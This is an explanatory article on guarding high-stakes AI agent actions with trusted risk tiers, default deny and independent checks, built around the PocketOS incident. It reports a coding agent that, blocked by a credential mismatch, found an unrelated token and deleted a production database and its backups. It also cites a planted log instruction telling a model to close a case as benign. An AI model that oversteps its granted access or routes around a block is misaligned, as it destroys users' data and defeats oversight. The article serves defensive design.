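# Defence in depth for high-stakes agent actions: trusted risk tiers, default deny and independent re-checks

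## Serious agent actions and the faults a safeguard must survive

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several controls, so that if one fails, another can still prevent damage. Security engineers have long applied it to networks and operating systems, and it is now useful for AI agents too. An agent consists of a language model that calls software tools to carry out a task, and the program that runs the model. Companies now let agents restart servers, issue refunds and clean up cloud storage, and most of this work does little harm when it goes wrong. A high-stakes action is one that can't be undone or that seriously harms people outside the task, such as deleting a customer database or sending a large payment.

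Companies guard such actions with more software, which has faults too. For example, someone overwrites a record, or a server keeps using an old configuration file. A safeguard that works only when all its parts are correct will eventually allow an action it was meant to stop.

### From a proposal to an effect

A language model produces only text, which cannot delete anything by itself. Suppose an operations agent needs to free up storage. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, such as `delete_volume` with the argument `vol-17`. (A volume is a virtual disk that a cloud provider rents out.) The program around the model passes the request to the gate, a program outside the model that allows, holds or refuses each tool call. If the gate allows the request, it goes to the executing service, the system that carries out the operation. There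 is nothing to undo until this service acts. In this example the service is the cloud provider, but elsewhere it might be a bank or a database.

The executing service acts only on requests that carry a credential it accepts. This is usually an API token, a long secret string that a program attaches to each request it sends to another program's interface (its API). In most cases, anyone who holds the string can use its authority. In a sound design the model therefore holds no token, since anything in its input can appear in its output. The program around the model holds a credential that identifies the agent and can be used only to submit requests to the gate. The gate holds the credential that the executing service accepts, and only the executing service controls the storage. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* adds that an agent should never share its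 user's identity. If they share one, nobody can give the agent narrower permissions than the user has, or tell afterwards which of them acted.

The arrangement fails if the agent can find the executing service's credential somewhere else. The agent can then send its own request directly to the service, and the gate never runs. This happened at a small software company in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

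PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage their reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its database on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X about thirty hours later, when the data was still missing.

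By his account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to call `volumeDelete` in a single request. The volume held production data, the live records that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could still restore was three months old. He had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could delete anything.

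In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete` on a production volume, and that the token gave access to everything in the account. He also confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, while deletions made by hand in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway staff knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explains that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard.

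Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens, though by less than it seems. Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", meaning that any token could do anything. Abdelwahab answers that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, but that the page for creating tokens failed to make the choice obvious. As he describes them, though, these scopes limit where a token works but not what it may do there. If Crane's domains belonged to his production services, a token confined to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

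Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch and the nine seconds. Railway could see a request arrive but not the work that led up to it. Abdelwahab repeats that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but offers no evidence beyond what Crane had published. The agent's written "confession" is the most quoted part of the affair and the weakest evidence in it. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the model produced a plausible explanation from the conversation, including the admission that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation may be right, but it was written after the event and is not a log of how the model arrived at the call.

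Railway restored the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane relays the news from Railway's chief executive and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data again. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the recovery took no more than an hour, which must be counted from when the chief executive stepped in, because Crane had already waited more than a day. Techzine reported that some months of data could not be fully recovered, but both parties contradict this, and the report probably describes the situation before the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that the API call deleted the backups' entries along with the volume, so the backups looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site.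 He does not specify which copy the engineers used.

The deletion turned out to be reversible, but it was still a high-stakes action. On the Saturday morning, customers were at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions that it applies to dashboard deletions. That would have been ample time for Crane, who was writing to Railway's executives within ten minutes, but it would help less if an owner did not notice the deletion.

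### One request and three faults

Nothing outside the model stopped the PocketOS agent. Most companies that give an agent serious powers will want a gate, but it is harder to work out what happens when the gate is in place and something it relies on is wrong.

The operations agent's call to delete vol-17 is an example. The volume is labelled "staging", but some weeks ago an engineer moved a production database onto it and nobody changed the label. Under the company's current rule, an agent may delete a volume only after a named engineer has approved the deletion. To apply the rule, the gate looks up the action's tier in a stored table. The tier is the action's class of seriousness, and it determines which checks the action must pass. If the tier requires an approval, the gate looks for one in the request. The gate loads its rules from a policy file when it starts. When all of this works,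 the gate holds the call and an engineer has a chance to discover what is on the disk. Any one of three faults is enough to let the call through.

(a) *A serious action is now listed as routine.* An attacker, a faulty script, or an administrator who edited the wrong line may have changed the table. The gate looks up `delete_volume` and allows the call, because routine actions need no approval.

(b) *The request cites an approval nobody gave.* The table is correct this time, and the request cites an approval by the on-call engineer. The model may have made the reference up or copied it from a support ticket where somebody planted it. A gate that checks only whether the approval field is filled in will allow the call.

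(c) *The gate runs last month's policy.* A month ago the company let agents delete volumes automatically. It no longer does, but this copy of the gate never loaded the new policy file.

In each of these cases, the gate's program runs as written, and more thorough testing of its logic would find no fault, except perhaps in (b), where the requirements were too weak. The program relies on a false premise: a table entry, a claim in a request, or the assumption that a file is current. The stale label on vol-17 increases the risk because a person who glances at the request is likely to approve it too.

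### Defence in depth and mutual distrust

Microsoft sorts the controls around an agent into four layers: the model and its training; run-time protections such as content filters and logging; the application, with the permissions and workflows that developers code into it; and how the product is presented to users. Microsoft considers no layer sufficient alone, but says the application layer matters most because it turns a model's uncertain behaviour into fixed outcomes. It also advises that code should decide when a human must review an action, because a model that makes this decision can reason its way to skipping the review.

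That deals with a model that goes wrong, but not with fault (a) or fault (c). Both are in the application layer, where the code, running exactly as written, would skip the review.

Suppose the cloud provider adds its own check and refuses any deletion that the gate has not marked as authorised. The two controls are separate programs run by different companies, but fault (a) still destroys the database. The gate reads the corrupted entry and marks the request as authorised, and the provider allows the deletion because of that mark. The provider's check uses no other evidence, so it cannot catch the gate's mistake.

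Mutual distrust is the rule that no check accepts another check's verdict without evidence of its own. Under this rule, the provider would check for itself whether a running production database is using vol-17, whatever tier the gate has assigned. It would also require the engineer's approval in a form the agent could not have produced, and compare the policy version the gate applied with the one now in force. Each of these tests addresses one of the three faults without relying on the gate having been right.

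*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report that a panel of specialists prepared for the US Air Force, noted that computers in a network generally accepted one another's messages as valid on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure. A malicious user who gained control of one machine might therefore compromise the whole network. The same observation applies when a gate, an approval service and a cloud provider accept one another's messages on that basis.

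Defence in depth and mutual distrust both require more than repeating the same check. If a company requires three gates to agree but all three read the same table, fault (a) will make them all give the same wrong answer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several checks fail together. PocketOS had two protections that looked like defence in depth but were only repetition. Crane points out that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules both told the agent to avoid destructive operations, and that both failed at once. This is to be expected, because both were text given to the same model, so one bad judgement was enough to get past them. The other protection was the backups, which disappeared with the original data, and Crane came to believe that copies like these protect against very little.

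Mutual distrust adds work and delay. Every check needs its own route to the facts, ideally to an authoritative source, which is the one record or service treated as final for a given fact and which the agent cannot write to. Two routes will sometimes disagree for innocent reasons, and the work must wait while somebody investigates. The extra effort is hardly worthwhile for restarting a test server, but it is small compared with the harm of wrongly deleting vol-17.

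### What a check must be like before anyone can rely on it

Anderson's report is better known for a different idea, the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. The report sets three requirements for it:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run without passing through it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
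- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

Anderson shows how demanding this is with a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, the monitor has between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

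The same three requirements explain why an instruction in a prompt is not a safeguard in this sense. Crane himself calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". One example is the rule that the PocketOS agent quoted back to its owner, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Nothing invokes such a rule. It is part of the text from which the model computes its next words, so it makes some outputs less likely, but no program checks the finished tool call against it. (The rule did not even cover this case, since git is a tool for managing versions of code and the agent deleted a volume through a web request.) Nor is the rule tamper-proof, because every document, web page and error message that the agent reads becomes part of the same text and can counteract it. The rule is short, but the mechanism that applies it is the whole model, with billions of numerical parameters, and nobody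 can test that completely.

Instructions of this kind do not count as one of the checks, but they are still worth writing because they probably reduce how often an agent proposes a destructive action that the gate must catch.

If the entry for `delete_volume` in a reference monitor's list is wrong, even a perfect monitor will enforce the wrong entry. One could read the tamper-proof requirement as covering the list as well. In that case, the table of tiers and everyone with permission to edit it belong to the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Anderson also states that the concept assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that the communications between them are protected and that the hardware works. In fault (b), the identification assumption fails.

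*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Saltzer and Schroeder published three years after Anderson's work, set out eight design principles. One is fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses anything not expressly permitted. Two others bear directly on vol-17. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when people tend to switch checks off. It also requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request came from. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that designers are tempted to gain speed by reusing the result of an earlier check, but that result will be wrong if the authority has since changed. Fault (c) is similar because the gate does check each request, but against an authority that the company has since withdrawn.

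Their other principle is separation of privilege, which they credit to the computer scientist Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different programs, people or organisations, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way. The benefit depends on keeping the keys separate and on neither holder trusting the other, and it is easy to lose without noticing. If the gate holds one key to vol-17 and an approval service holds the other, but the approval service signs whatever the gate forwards, the gate in practice controls both keys.

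Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. The Railway token broke a third principle, least privilege, which is that every program should have only the powers its job requires. The token was for managing domains, which didn't require the power to delete disks.

### Digests and signatures

Keeping the keys apart requires a way for one program to recognise what another has approved, and two cryptographic tools provide it. The first, a digest, is a short fingerprint computed from data. Any change to the data changes the digest, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct different data with the same digest. A request to delete vol-17 therefore has a different digest from a request to delete vol-18, so a service can check whether the request it received is the one an engineer saw. A digest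 does not show who approved the request, because anyone can compute it.

A digital signature identifies the signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a value from the data, usually from its digest. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the value came from that private key and that the data has not changed since. If the on-call engineer signs approvals with a key that the agent cannot reach, the first service that checks the signature will reject an invented reference, which stops fault (b).

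A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular key on particular data, but not that the data is true or that the signer read it. If a volume labelled "staging" actually holds the production database, an engineer can sign its deletion without knowing that production data will be lost. A private key in a file on the agent's machine offers about as much protection as the PocketOS token did, because the agent may be able to read the key and sign requests itself.

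## Who decides how serious an action is

An engineer's signature protects vol-17 only if the gate requires one, so anyone who can get `delete_volume` classified as routine can bypass the approval system without having to compromise it.

### Tiers and the checks they bring

*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agents that run unattended, sorts actions into five tiers by how far their effects reach and whether anyone can undo them. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without involving an operator. Notify actions are medium-risk and run while an operator is told. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person's approval. The table shows the lecture's five tiers, each with the AWS tier that seems closest.

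| Tier | Examples | Default control | Nearest AWS tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading code, inspecting logs | Automatic, with narrow credentials | Autonomous |
| Local reversible | Editing a private copy of the code, running tests | Automatic, with a record of changes and a clean-up | Autonomous |
| Shared reversible | A draft code change, an object in staging | Notification, stable identity | Notify |
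| External consequential | Sending email, publishing grades, deploying software | A person approves the exact action | Approve |
| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a root key | Two people, or an emergency override | Approve |

The lecture allows the emergency override only with stronger identity checks, logging and a review afterwards.

A second page of the same guidance, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, instead sorts actions by how many reviewers they need. Read-only operations need none, low-risk writes need one, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter. The two pages are not quite consistent, since a small reversible edit needs no reviewer under the first but needs one under the second. A company has to choose between them, and either choice has drawbacks. AWS warns that people who must review everything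 start approving without reading.

The lecture's rule is that "the boundary follows impact, not implementation difficulty", so deleting vol-17 belongs in the top tier even though it takes one line of code. In the lecture's examples, an object in staging sits two tiers lower, so much depends on the label. If the gate relies on the word "staging", the deletion needs a notification instead of two people's approval. Notification is a useful control only while people can still reverse the action, and here it reaches the database team after the data is gone.

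The lecture also distinguishes the risk tier from simpler checks on a request. A call to delete vol-17 is valid because it has the right fields and names a volume that exists, but its validity does not indicate how much damage the deletion would do.

### The confused deputy

A gate has permissions that the agent lacks, and it uses them at the agent's request. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a similar arrangement that failed at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the operating system let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there,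 and the compiler overwrote the billing data with debugging output.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It also could not refuse every name in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to files in it. A list of sensitive names would need updating whenever somebody added a file.

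Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of the user who ran it. The compiler could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose, so that a request to open the billing file on the user's authority would fail, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so a user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of a program free of the flaw. They relate it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data must not influence trusted results.

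The gate in front of vol-17 is a deputy of this kind. It can delete any volume, but the agent cannot delete volumes itself. If the agent asks it to delete "vol-17, an unused staging disk, routine" and the gate relies on that description, the agent can control how the gate uses its authority, and so can anyone who influenced the agent. The gate has to get the requested action from the agent, but it must use another source to determine how serious that action is.

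Hardy's remedy helps here too. The gate could submit the request with a credential that works only on staging storage, so the provider would refuse to delete a production volume. This protects vol-17 only if the provider distinguishes staging from production by what the volumes hold. If it relies on the same stale label, it will accept the credential and delete the volume.

### Where a tier can come from

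The model writes **the agent's claim** about how serious an action is, and anyone whose text reaches the model can influence that claim. If it understates how serious the action is and the gate relies on it, the action runs with no further check. AWS's security page rules out classification by a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request. Fixed rules should decide how serious the action is, and a model's opinion may be an extra input that those rules check again.

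*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares automatic methods of spotting risky actions on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with malicious instructions planted in them. The paper's own method did best, missing 3.9% of risky cases and flagging 36.7% of harmless ones. Another method, Sentinel, missed 5.0% but flagged 89.8% of harmless cases, and Progent missed 46.5% of risky ones. All of them ran with GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models may well do better. Even so, an evaluator that misses about one risky call in 25 should not be the only protection for a production database.

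Researchers have also tried to predict risk from the model's internal activity instead of relying on its claims. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a small classifier predicted the risk tier of the next tool call with 90.3% accuracy on one model. Most of this accuracy came from easy cases, as it correctly identified 818 low-risk calls and only 24 medium-risk ones. It was weakest at the medium-risk boundary, where a gate would need it to decide whether to involve a person.

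Many systems store a proposed action in a file or queue until the gate handles it, and the stored record may include a risk tier. Any program or person that can write to that file or queue can change the tier, so even if a careful classifier marked an action "irreversible", a later edit can make it "routine". If the agent writes the record, the tier is only the agent's claim. The gate can avoid these problems by working out the tier again from the operation and its arguments when it reads the record.

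**A registry fixed in code** is a table inside the gate's program that assigns a tier to each operation. Only people who can change and release the gate can edit the table, so the agent can't, unless its job includes deploying that software. A wrong entry, such as fault (a), affects every call to the operation, whichever volume the call names. Errors can also enter when somebody first fills in the table. *RATION* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, has a language model label each tool as read, write or execute based on its declared interface. A registry built this way inherits any errors in the declaration.

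**The owner of the target.** A registry can record that deleting a volume is permanent, but not what is on vol-17 today. The team or service responsible for the data can record that, and only that team or service should be able to change the record. The "staging" label was once an owner's record, but it stayed correct only as long as people remembered to update it. If the database service instead keeps a list of the volumes its production databases are using, moving a database updates the list automatically. If the list is wrong about one volume, only that volume is at risk.

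### Tool annotations

The remaining source is the description that comes with the tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside servers. Each server lists its tools and can attach annotations to them, including four yes-or-no hints about risk. Whoever writes or controls the server decides what the annotations contain.

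The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The defaults are cautious. According to the reference documentation that Model Context Protocol publishes for its Python library, a tool with no annotations counts as one that:

- changes its environment
- may do so destructively
- is not safe to call twice
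- may interact with outside systems.

A `delete_volume` tool whose author wrote no annotations would therefore count as destructive, which is correct.

In a blog post, the protocol's maintainers advise using annotations as one input among several and relying on enforced controls for guarantees, because a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They also admit that most applications treat installing a server as proof that it is trustworthy, so the specification's condition has little effect. When the protocol's designers first discussed annotations, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use a flag it can't trust. One answer is for the gate to let any server's annotation raise a tier but only a trusted server's annotation lower one, since a dishonest server gains nothing by calling its own tool destructive.

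An honest tool description can still mislead. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) gives the example of a tool whose description says it will "process local files". That phrase could describe a tool that searches files or one that deletes them.

Many tools have no annotations. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on the reachable remote servers in MCP's official registry and found no annotations on 26% of them. Only 3.1% were annotated as destructive. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools, all fully annotated, and without that publisher the share lacking annotations rises to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In that sample, 72 servers annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so whether a tool has annotations depends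 mostly on its publisher and hardly at all on how dangerous it is.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 269 tools that they had classed as destructive with 25 open-source applications. After weighting the tools to represent the registry, they found that 60.7% of the pairs required no human approval by default. They estimated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools wrongly marked as safe. Counting destructive tools that the automated search had missed raises the 5.4% figure to at least 10.6% across a wider group of 41 applications and developer kits. These figures may be somewhat high, because human annotators judged a few of the "destructive" actions, such as renaming a project, to be reversible.

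The cautious default therefore provides most of the benefit, but it also triggers prompts for many harmless tools. Among tools that the search flagged but closer reading found harmless, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many needless prompts will probably stop reading them.

### Blacklight: an agent's tier with a fixed minimum

Blacklight is an open-source program for investigating and cleaning up hacked web servers. Its author built it with an AI coding tool during a six-day hackathon in April 2026, so it is a useful example of a design but offers little evidence of how the design works in practice. A language model in the cloud analyzes logs and files from the server and proposes steps. A program on the server, called the runner, carries them out with administrator privileges.

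As R-fx Networks' *Action Tiers & Safety Gates* explains, the agent writes each step into a record with a field named `action_tier`, which it sets to auto, suggested or destructive. The records wait in a store that the agent can both read and write, according to R-fx Networks. An automatic step runs without confirmation. A suggested one waits until the operator has seen the proposed change. For a destructive step the operator must confirm each operation separately, and the runner makes a backup first. (Operations that the runner does not recognise have a tier of their own, and it refuses them by default.)

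The first version of the runner acted on whatever the agent wrote in the field. R-fx Networks' *Built with Claude Code* describes a test in which the agent marked `clean.cron`, a step that removes scheduled jobs, as automatic. The runner would have applied it without showing anyone the change. The author then gave the runner its own table of operation classes, and every operation in the "clean" group now counts as destructive whatever the agent wrote. R-fx Networks' *CLI Reference* states this rule as "verb class always wins".

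The project still calls for the agent to classify how serious each action is, because the agent has information the runner lacks. The agent has examined the evidence and formed a hypothesis about the attack, so it can tell whether a new rule for the web server's request filter is a tentative guess or blocks a confirmed attack pattern. The runner, which has only a list of operations, cannot make that distinction, and neither could any fixed table.

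However, attackers wrote some of the evidence that makes the agent a good judge. R-fx Networks' *Security Model* includes a sample log entry in which the visitor's browser identification contains an instruction to mark the activity as benign and close the case. Blacklight puts markers around such text and tells the model to treat it as inert. That probably helps, but it relies on the model under attack to follow Blacklight's instruction.

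The runner's override is also limited. According to the security page, it applies when an operation's class is destructive. A new filter rule is not in that class, although it changes how the server handles requests for every website on it. Under the tier scheme, an operator should see such a rule before it runs, but under the argument for agent classification, a rule for a confirmed pattern can run automatically once it has passed a test for false alarms. If so, the agent's confidence helps determine whether a person looks at the rule, and a bad rule could block legitimate visitors until somebody removed it.

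Blacklight handles malware signatures better. The runner applies a new signature automatically only if it matches nothing in a stored collection of harmless files, a test that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. If designers can turn the agent's knowledge into a test like this, they don't need its opinion of the tier. Otherwise, they can safely use that opinion to raise a tier but not to lower one.

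### The highest tier wins

A simple rule puts this into practice: the effective tier is the highest that any source reports. The tiers must have a single order for "highest" to have a meaning, as in *AgentTrust* (2026), a system for intercepting agents' tool calls, which ranks risk as none, low, medium, high or critical. If the sources report tiers t₁ to tₙ, then

effective tier = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

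Suppose an action belongs in tier 5. If one source reports 5, the maximum is 5 even when every other source reports 1. An attacker who wants the action to pass as routine has to lower every source's rating, so one accurate source prevents understatement. The rule is also fragile, because a single faulty source that always reports 5 sends every action to two-person approval, and work stops if nobody has time to approve them.

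The gate must also treat a missing report as the highest tier. Otherwise an attacker could disconnect the accurate source instead of tampering with its data.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two ratings, routine and serious, and that three sources each make a mistake one time in 20, in either direction and independently of one another. Under the highest-tier rule, a serious action is rated routine only if all three sources are wrong, which happens one time in 8,000, but a routine action is rated serious about 14% of the time. A majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time in either direction, and a single source is wrong 5% of the time. The highest-tier rule is the right choice when a missed deletion does far more harm than a needless delay. Its advantage shrinks when sources make the same mistakes, as the agent's claim and a field that the agent filled in always will.

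For vol-17, we assume the claim and the pending field both list the deletion as routine because the agent read the label. The tool's annotation marks the deletion as destructive, the registry lists every volume deletion as irreversible, and the owner's record is the database service's list of volumes in use. "Holds" means the gate waits for human approval.

| What is wrong | Sources that rate the deletion as serious | Highest tier | Majority of five | Registry alone | Owner's record alone |
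|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | Annotation, registry, owner's record | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The label and the registry, as in fault (a) | Annotation, owner's record | Holds | Allows | Allows | Holds |
| The label and the owner's record | Annotation, registry | Holds | Allows | Holds | Allows |
| All five sources | None | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Nothing: the database has moved away and the disk is empty | Annotation, registry | Holds needlessly | Allows | Holds needlessly | Allows |

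Majority voting does badly because two of the five votes, the claim and the pending field, are not independent. Anyone who misleads the agent controls both and needs only one more source for a majority. More fundamentally, the sources cover different facts. The registry describes what an operation does, and the owner's record describes what is on the disk. Three less informed sources should not be able to outvote the database service on whether its own database is using vol-17.

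A single authoritative source is easier to run because everyone knows which record to correct and fewer harmless actions are held up. But when that source is wrong, no other source catches the error, as the second and third rows show. The two ideas can be combined by making each source authoritative for one fact. The registry is authoritative on whether anyone can undo the operation, and the owner's record on what the target holds. The gate then takes the higher of the two tiers they imply.

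The owner has to rate the action and its target together, because the combination can be more serious than either part. Detaching a disk is reversible, and reading from a production disk may be harmless, but detaching a production disk at noon takes the service down. Separate ratings for "detach" and for the disk could both be too low.

### Verbs, shells and amounts

The last row of the table shows the problem with rating an operation by its name alone. If the registry puts every `delete_volume` in the top tier, two people must approve the removal of each empty test disk. If it uses a lower tier, the owner's record is almost the only protection for vol-17. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when small models should hand a step over to larger ones, assigns the tier to the whole call, meaning the tool together with its arguments. Its top tier includes deleting a recurring calendar event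 and cancelling an externally organised meeting with a notice to everyone. The paper offers these tiers as research labels and does not claim that they form a security standard, but a gate also needs to distinguish between calls to the same tool.

Alternatively, the company could split the operation. It could give the agent a `delete_scratch_volume` tool with a credential that works only in an area for disposable disks, and rate that tool low-risk in code. It would then have to make sure that nobody can attach a production database to a disk in that area, or the vol-17 problem would recur there.

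A general shell tool is harder to rate because it accepts any command as text. The same tool can list a directory or erase a disk, and the PocketOS deletion was a single web request of the kind any shell with network access can send. A gate that searches the text for dangerous words can miss a command that downloads and runs a script, because the dangerous part never appears in the request. LobeHub, one of the applications that Yao and colleagues examined, asks before running blacklisted shell commands but lets an ordinary delete call to an added server through. The registry must therefore rate a shell by the worst thing it can do with the files, network access and credentials available to it. Removing these reduces the actual risk, so the shell can be given a lower tier. Blacklight gives the agent no shell tool. The agent chooses from named operations with defined arguments, and the runner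 has no operation that erases the whole disk.

With payments, the tier often depends on the amount. A company might let an agent refund up to 50 dollars by itself and require approval above that. The gate must then read the amount from the argument that the payment service will use, and in the same units. Many payment services count in cents, so a gate that takes 5000 to mean dollars will stop a 50-dollar refund, and the opposite mistake lets a large payment through. (An agent can also stay below any threshold by making many small payments, which a tier for a single call cannot catch.)

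Sometimes the request contains no amount. A call to refund every order that matches a filter might cover three orders or 30,000, and a call to delete every volume tagged "staging" could be just as hard to size. The gate can first run the filter without changing anything, count the matches and add up the money, then set the tier from the result. If it can't work out the total, it should use the tier for the largest amount the call could move.

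## Refusing actions the system does not recognise

The highest-tier rule helps only if the operation is in the gate's registry. Suppose the cloud provider releases `recycle_volume`, which wipes a disk and returns it to the shared pool, and the agent's tools include it before anyone at the company has rated it. The gate has no entry for `recycle_volume` but must still allow or refuse the call. Under default deny, it refuses any operation the company has not expressly permitted. Default allow would let the agent wipe vol-17, because nobody has prohibited the operation.

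Default deny uses an allowlist of actions the agent may take, while default allow uses a denylist of actions it may not take.

### The argument for fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusing by default because the designers of a large system will overlook some of the things in it. If the designers make a mistake in a list of permissions, the system tends to refuse somebody who should have access, which is safe and soon noticed because that person can't do their work. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

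Designers can overlook more when they build agents, because an agent can produce the same effect in many ways. To destroy the data on vol-17, it could call `delete_volume`, delete the project that contains the volume, overwrite the disk from a server with access to it, or write a script that does any of these. Designers using a denylist would have to list every such route, whereas with an allowlist they list only the ones the company wants to permit.

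Recent evidence also suggests that mistakes in prohibitions go unnoticed. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that puts a separate validating program between an agent and its tools. Fokou deliberately attacked the system and found that the first version of its prohibitions had missed files that commonly hold credentials, the computer's list of user accounts, and the system's own internal directory. An agent doing ordinary work might have read those files for months without causing any visible problem.

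A missing permission entry leads to a refusal, but an entry that is too broad grants excess access, which nobody complains about. Crane, for example, learned that his domain token could delete disks only when an agent used it to delete one.

Refusals can go unnoticed too. A person who can't get access asks for help, but an agent may look for another route and then report success. The PocketOS deletion began when a credential mismatch stopped the agent and it looked for a different token. A refusal is safe only if the other routes are also closed, and the gate should report it to the people who maintain the list as well as to the agent. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents that tells the model, after each denial, not to attempt the same thing by other means. This probably helps, but the model may not follow the instruction.

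### Five kinds of unknown

"Unrecognised" covers several different situations, and the gate should not handle them all in the same way.

| What is unknown | Example | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | `recycle_volume` has no entry in the registry | Refuse, and tell the registry's maintainers |
| An argument | `delete_volume` arrives with a field the gate has never seen | Refuse the whole call |
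| The target | The database service has no record of vol-17, or two volumes share the name | Refuse until the storage team identifies the disk |
| The current policy | The policy service does not answer | Retry briefly, then refuse serious actions |
| The approver's decision | The on-call engineer does not reply | Refuse at a deadline, then let the agent ask someone else |

Dropping an unfamiliar argument and forwarding the rest of the request can change what the action does. If the dropped field was `dry_run: true`, which asks the provider to rehearse a deletion without carrying it out, the provider would perform a real deletion. Missing fields call for the same caution. According to R-fx Networks, Blacklight's runner rejects a destructive step that arrives without the proposed change attached.

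An unresolvable target is dangerous because an empty result is easy to misread. If the gate queries a service for the production databases that use vol-17 and gets back an empty list, either no database uses the volume or the service has no record of it. The gate should require explicit confirmation that the service has a record of the volume and that the volume is free.

Parallax waits 300 seconds by default for an approver to respond, then denies the action. It also limits how many requests it sends, so that an attacker cannot wear people down until they approve without reading. An engineer who is asleep may not answer within five minutes, and a company could allow much longer for a storage clean-up. The gate should record that nobody answered, so that the denial is not mistaken for a judgement that the deletion was a bad idea.

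Sometimes nobody is available to approve an agent's actions. In one case that Jin and colleagues describe, a scheduler starts an unattended agent that writes a daily digest. The company must decide beforehand what the agent may do, and if a refused operation stops the agent from finishing, the run ends with a visible error.

### How existing systems treat unmatched actions

Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access policies, denies any request that no rule permits. Companies that use it therefore get default deny without configuring it.

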